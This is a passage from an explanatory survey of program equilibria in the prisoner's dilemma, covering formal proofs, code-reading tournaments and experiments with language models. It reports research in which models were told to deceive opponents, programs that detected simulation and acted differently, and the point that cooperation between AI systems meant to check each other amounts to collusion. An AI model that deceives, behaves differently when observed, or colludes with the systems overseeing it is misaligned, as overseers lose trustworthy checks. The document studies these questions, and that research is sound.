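Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months, and Lean checked every proof. A reader still has to check that ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and program output, match the intended concepts.

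More than half of the code proves a bound on the cost of verifying a proof inside the system. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this cost grows in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for S, in which the cost grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16 in the length. This is enough because the argument for Löb's theorem only requires verifying proofs that are very short compared with k.

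They also found a mistake in the 2022 paper, which gives DIMCID against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and says that both cooperate. In fact DIMCID defects:

1. DIMCID looks for a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". This conditional is true whenever DIMCID defects, because its first half is then false.
2. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore lead to a short proof of the conditional. DIMCID would find it and defect.
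3. By the bounded theorem, DIMCID does defect once its limit is large enough.

The argument doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so DIMCID defects against everyone, like DefectBot. This also answers another of the 2022 paper's open questions. DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, so both defect when they meet. The same reasoning doesn't make CIMCIC cooperate with everyone, because a proof that CIMCIC cooperates establishes only the first half of its conditional. CIMCIC still has to prove that the opponent cooperates.

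### Proving that a search fails

Duclaux and colleagues examined all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program against itself, and determined the moves in 69. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove, within its limit, that a proof search with the same limit fails.

For any particular limit, S can prove that a failed search fails, since this is a finite check. The difficulty is the length of the proof. It would be convenient if a proof of at most k symbols were always enough to show what a program does after a failed search of length k. The following program, a version of the diagonal step, rules this out:

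```
AntiBot(k)(opponent's text):
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows
    "AntiBot(k) outputs D on reading AntiBot(k)'s text": output C
    otherwise: output D
```

Suppose AntiBot plays its copy. If it found a proof in S of at most k symbols that the copy defects, it would cooperate. The copy would do the same, so S would have proved something false. Since S is sound, the search fails and AntiBot defects. The search would have found any proof of this with at most k symbols, so every proof in S that AntiBot defects is longer than k symbols.

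The same question comes up with less contrived programs than AntiBot. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot(k)'s. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot(k), that statement is false, so CupodTrollBot(k) finds no proof and cooperates.

CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot because it finds no proof of at most k symbols that DupocBot is CupodBot. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove, also within k symbols, that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, so it needs a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate and get 2. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets 0. Nobody knows which of these happens for large k.

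CupodTrollBot would avoid the problem if it compared the two texts directly, as CliqueBot does. Its move against each opponent would stay the same, and DupocBot could use a short record of the comparison to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

The same obstacle arises for CupodBot against CIMCIC, another open question from 2022. If CIMCIC proves its conditional in time, both cooperate. If it doesn't, but CupodBot proves that CIMCIC will defect, both defect. If both searches fail, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

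### How long is a proof of limited consistency?

These cases are related to an older question in logic. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If S had a proof of a contradiction in slightly under k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a proof of anything, including "DupocBot is CupodBot". So a proof that CupodTrollBot's search fails can be extended by a few lines to show that S has no proof of a contradiction in slightly under k symbols. If DupocBot can find its proof within the limit, then S can prove Con(n) in about n symbols.

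In 1979, the logician Harvey Friedman showed that such proofs need at least nᵋ symbols, for some ε above 0, and asked whether a polynomial number would be enough (Pudlák 2016, *Incompleteness in the finite domain*). Pudlák later showed that it would, and raised the lower bound to about n/log² n for one kind of proof system. For n = 1,000,000 and logarithms to base 2, that lower bound is about 2,500, ignoring a constant factor. A polynomial upper bound might be n², or a trillion. DupocBot needs about n symbols, which is between the two bounds.

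The lower bound also helps explain why DupocBot's proof search is so much easier against its copy than against CupodTrollBot. *DupocBot cooperates with its copy* has a single proof for all large k, and substituting a particular k adds only about log k symbols. Consistency has no such general proof. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that if a system proved its own consistency outright, substitution would give a proof of Con(n) in about log n symbols. For large n this is less than nᵋ, which contradicts Friedman's bound, so the bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

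### PrudentBot with a limit

When proof search is unlimited, PrudentBot needs the stronger system PA+1 to prove that FairBot's search fails, because PA can't prove its own consistency. If the search is limited, PrudentBot doesn't need the extra axiom, but the proof may be too long. In Duclaux and colleagues' version of PrudentBot, both searches use S and have the same limit k. This program still defects against DefectBot and exploits CooperateBot. Whether it cooperates with DupocBot, or with its own copy, depends on whether there is a proof of at most k symbols that the other program's search fails. If there isn't, both players defect.

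Barasz and colleagues expected limited versions of all their programs to work "with the right parameters", but Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing results in logic were enough. A natural choice would be to give PrudentBot's second search a much higher limit than the first. Polynomial proofs of limited consistency suggest that this search could then succeed, though it would need far more computation.

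PrudentBot could also keep the stronger system for its second search. With the axiom that S is consistent, Con(n) follows for any particular n in about log n symbols, so a short proof would show that a search in S fails. It is probably much harder to prove in S that an opponent's search in the stronger system fails. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that a system has no polynomial-length proofs of limited consistency for the stronger system formed by adding the original system's consistency as an axiom. If this is right, a program that searches only in S could need an enormous limit to find such a proof.

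## What happens when such programs are written, matched and given less information?

Theorists who design a program usually choose its opponents too, whereas a tournament tests it against programs that other people submit. In 2013, Alex Mennen organised an online tournament of the one-shot game in which programs could read each other's code. He knew of no earlier tournament that allowed this.

Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a language that makes it easy to run another program's text. Every program played every other once and had ten seconds to output a move. A program that failed to do so scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Looping forever was therefore never better than defecting. The program with the highest total won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

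The top three of the 21 entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. The winner defected about 80% of the time, and the other two defected with a probability of 50%.

Luck had a lot to do with this. Three people submitted CooperateBot, and their identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28, while only five points separated first place from fourth. A participant later ran the tournament another 100 times.

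| Program | Score in the tournament | Average over 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with CooperateBot, otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.1 |
| Copies the opponent's move if the opponent passes an extra test, otherwise defects | 34 | 36.2 |
| Defects 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Tosses a fair coin (two entries) | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 |
| CooperateBot (three entries) | 24, 26 and 28 | 26.1 |

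The program that did best in the reruns waited because some opponents would simulate it more than once and run out of time. Those opponents then got 0 instead of the 1 they would have got for defecting, while the waiting program got 1 either way. The delay therefore made sense only because entrants were competing for first place.

Competing for rank can also make cooperation unattractive. Suppose four programs, A to D, play each other with the standard payoffs. If A and B cooperate with each other and all other pairs defect, A gets 4 and ties for first. If every pair cooperates except A and D, A gets 5 but ranks below B and C, which get 6 each.

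Many entrants also misjudged what others would submit or made mistakes. The entrant who wrote the copying program had expected many similar entries and a lot of mutual cooperation, but the program never cooperated in the original run. Another program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran code itself. A third entrant noticed that their program cooperated with DefectBot and defected against itself, and submitted it anyway.

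We can therefore learn little from the tournament about which programs are best in theory. Before the deadline, one participant had posted a program that works like εGroundedFairBot. Another participant advised against relying on Löb's theorem, because an entry would need to contain a theorem prover that could reason about itself and its opponent. Even a perfect FairBot would have given up points by cooperating with the three CooperateBots, although it would have defected against the programs that chose at random, which was the best reply to them.

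### A tournament with 240-character programs

A later tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold was better suited to simulation. Programs could have at most 240 characters of JavaScript. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 games with the standard payoffs, and a program's score for the match was its average payoff per game. Programs received the opponent's code, the history of the match and a function for running other programs.

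Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* received 62 submissions, but the organiser disqualified 20, mostly for errors or for changing forbidden variables. Each of the remaining 42 played 42 matches, including one against itself. Each would have scored 84 if all had cooperated and 42 if all had defected. The average was 59.5, or 1.42 per game, which means about 42% of moves were cooperative.

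The winner scored 85 and was the only program to beat universal cooperation. It worked as follows:

1. Simulate the opponent's next move, and its moves in the following two games if the winner defected twice.
2. If the opponent would cooperate and then answer both defections by defecting, play tit for tat.
3. Otherwise, defect, unless the opponent is an exact copy.

One program simulated its opponent, giving the simulated opponent the text of tit for tat instead of its own to avoid an infinite regress. This let it exploit CooperateBot while still cooperating with programs that punished defection.

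The winner also had to hide the simulation from its opponent. The organiser's function for running programs left traces that a program could detect, and some entries behaved differently when they found them. Simulation-based cooperation assumes that a program can't tell a simulation from the real game, so the winner's author rebuilt the function without the traces.

Some entries cooperated only with particular opponents, and four of these happened to help the winner. The winner's author calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without such help. Ordinary tit for tat, which doesn't read code, scored 66 and came tenth. The tournament shows that reading code can improve on a good repeated-game strategy, but it doesn't test whether reading code produces cooperation in a single game, because repetition alone can sustain cooperation.

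### Language models as programmers

Human entrants had limited time and often didn't know the programming language. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, had language models write the programs instead. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models could understand strategic code, using 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

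The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. Its accuracy was still 84.2% after the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the code with a random string, so it wasn't just recognising names such as "tit for tat". Models did worse on programs that randomised. The question is also easier than the one players face in a program game, because a pure cooperator doesn't react to anything. A player in a program game needs to know how the opponent will respond to the player's code.

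In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs for both players. Each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and could read its opponent's code. Both players then saw the code and results and wrote new programs. This happened ten times in each of ten separate runs. The researchers repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take each other's coins.

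The players had one of three instructions: to maximise their payoff, to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to maximise it using deception where that helped.

| Instruction | Typical changes between programs |
|---|---|
| Maximise payoff | A mixture of exploitation and defence |
| Maximise payoff without deception | Mostly countermeasures, and the most direct copying of the opponent |
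| Maximise payoff, with deception allowed | The most attempts at exploitation, and the only feints |

The deceptive players didn't score much more than their opponents in either game. One likely reason is that a trick stops working once the opponent reads the code that contains it. But both players used the same model, so neither had an advantage in spotting tricks. A stronger programmer might deceive a weaker one more successfully. As in the Manifold tournament, repetition gives the players a reason to cooperate even when they can't read each other's code.

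### Telling a language model that its opponent is similar

Language models can also choose moves directly, and their cooperation rates then vary widely from model to model, even in the same game with the same instructions. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro typically cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last.

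The symmetry argument concerns a single round against a player who reasons the same way. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and asked each model ten times at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, and GPT-4o chose unpredictably throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten trials at 80% but never at 100%, where the symmetry argument is strongest.

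Judging by their written reasoning, the models that cooperated seem to have done so mainly for their own benefit. They often treated the score as the probability s that the other player would make the same move. Most assumed that a player who didn't match them would defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 1/2. A few assumed that a player who didn't match them would make the opposite move, which raises the threshold to 3/4, as in the earlier calculation for inexact copies. GPT 5.4 mini tended to reason causally, treating the other player's move as fixed whatever the score.

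Kundu and colleagues turn this reasoning into an equilibrium concept. A player who considers changing strategy supposes that the other player will make the same change with probability b and will otherwise keep its current strategy. When b = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who leaves mutual defection expects 2b instead of 1, and a player who leaves mutual cooperation expects 3 − 2b instead of 2. When b is above 1/2, full cooperation is the only equilibrium. They offer the concept as a description of how models behave, and accept that a causal decision theorist would reject it.

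A high score doesn't mean that the opponent is similar in any way that matters. In another test, the researchers told models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of five models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as mostly irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Some models also cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. They may have taken the mention of similarity as a hint to cooperate.

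The researchers then calculated real scores by comparing how the models answered sets of questions. The game and the models stayed the same, but the results depended greatly on which questions were used. With scores based on moral questions, the models averaged 1.73 when they played each other, so about 73% of their moves were cooperative. With scores based on a very hard academic exam, on which their answers often differed, they averaged 1.02 and almost always defected.

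None of this quite tests what a model does against an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues cite a closer experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026), in which models learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether the other player was the same model. That fits the symmetry argument, since two runs of one model can receive different instructions or make different random choices.

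### When programs see only how different they are

In those experiments, the score was fixed before the model chose, so defecting couldn't lower it. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied a program game in which defecting could lower the score. As *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes the game, each program receives a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, but not the other program's code, and uses that number to choose a move or a probability of cooperating.

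A simple example shows when this can sustain cooperation. Suppose each player submits a program with a threshold between 0 and 1. A device multiplies the gap between the two thresholds by a sensitivity k, adds a random number between 0 and 1, and shows both programs the total. Each program cooperates if the total is no higher than its threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero, so the total never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

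Row could try to gain by submitting a slightly lower threshold, 1 − g. Column then cooperates with probability 1 − kg, and Row with probability 1 − (1 + k)g. With the standard payoffs, Row averages

(1 + k)g + 2(1 − kg) = 2 + (1 − k)g.

Row gains from the change if k is below 1 and loses if k is above 1. The table shows what happens if Row submits 0.8.

| Sensitivity (k) | Column cooperates | Row cooperates | Row's average |
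|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 70% | 2.1 |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 1.8 |

So the players don't need to read each other's code or even receive an exact measurement, but a change that makes Row defect more often has to reduce Column's cooperation enough to offset what Row gains. The players must also trust the device. Kundu and colleagues note that Oesterheld and colleagues assume a credible signal and leave open how to construct one.

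### When a player can change its move without detection

Duclaux and colleagues generalise this to other kinds of partial information. In their model, a program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. The list depends on the opponent's actual program. At one extreme, it assigns that program probability 1, as in the ordinary program game. At the other, it is the same for every opponent, so it gives no information about which one the program faces.

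They say that a player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program the player has submitted, they could replace it with one that makes any move they like and looks the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs are exactly the game's ordinary Nash equilibria without randomising. The proof for Row goes as follows:

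1. Suppose that Row and Column are in a program equilibrium and make the moves a and b.
2. Let x be Row's best reply to b. Row can submit a program that plays x and looks the same to Column.
3. Column's program receives the same information as before, so it still plays b.
4. Row can't gain from the switch, because the programs are in equilibrium. So a was already a best reply to b.

The same argument applies to Column, so (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, players can reach any such Nash equilibrium by submitting programs that always make its moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection.

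Even if only one player can deviate undetectably in the prisoner's dilemma, neither player cooperates in equilibrium. The player who can do so must defect in any equilibrium, and the other can then do better by submitting DefectBot than by cooperating.

The theorem shows that the amount of information matters less than whether it reveals how a program will act. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of testing an opponent on a set of inputs without seeing its code. If the real game uses an input outside that set, the opponent can pass every test and still defect.

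### Populations of eight programs

The theorem covers cases in which cooperation is impossible, but in other cases partial information may still be enough to support it. To study this, Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight programs, three of them from the 2013 tournament. A lone defector got 3, mutual cooperators got 2 each, mutual defectors got 0 each, and a lone cooperator got −1.

| Program | Rule | Moves against DupocBot (its own first) |
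|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | C, C |
| DefectBot | Always defects | D, D |
| TitForTatBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | C, C |
| DBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, otherwise cooperates | C, D |
| OBot | Cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | D, D |
| EBot | Cooperates if the opponent defects against DefectBot and cooperates with CooperateBot or EBot | C, D |
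| DupocBot | Cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent cooperates | C, C |
| CupodBot | Defects if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent defects | C, D |

The results for DBot and EBot against DupocBot depend on the length of proofs that a search fails, which is an open question. The main simulations assume that these proofs are too long for DupocBot to find.

The researchers found three groups of equilibria under full transparency when players could randomise over programs. Players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another. In the third, both players randomise over CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, and both cooperate 11/18 of the time.

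In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot cooperate with DupocBot and each other, but DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot, and OBot gets 3 against TitForTatBot. If a player submits CooperateBot with probability 6/9, TitForTatBot with probability 2/9 and DupocBot with probability 1/9, DefectBot averages 3 × 6/9 = 2 and OBot averages 2 × 6/9 + 3 × 2/9 = 2. Neither does better than a cooperator, which also gets 2, but either could if DupocBot were any rarer.

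The researchers also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. With full transparency, every population they tried ended in full cooperation. DupocBot sometimes took over completely, but usually survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. When the researchers instead assumed that DupocBot could find the disputed proofs, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

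The simulations then reduced transparency, measured as the fraction of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the available information removes. Each program had a caution level α and cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least α to facing an opponent it would cooperate with. Some simulations made programs that acted alike harder to tell apart, and others did the same for programs with similar code.

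| Caution level | Information based on | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Similar code | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | Similar behaviour | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | Similar behaviour | 0.48 |
| 1 | Either | 1 |

Above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, apart from a few narrow ranges in which they kept cycling. More cautious programs needed more transparency because they required greater certainty about which program they were facing. If DupocBot could find the disputed proofs, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in these thresholds partly because cooperation between AI systems that are supposed to check each other would be collusion.

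The low thresholds for similar code are probably too optimistic for a game in which people can write new programs. Players in these simulations all had to choose from the same eight programs, so nobody could exploit cooperators with a copy of DupocBot that had one line changed to make it defect.
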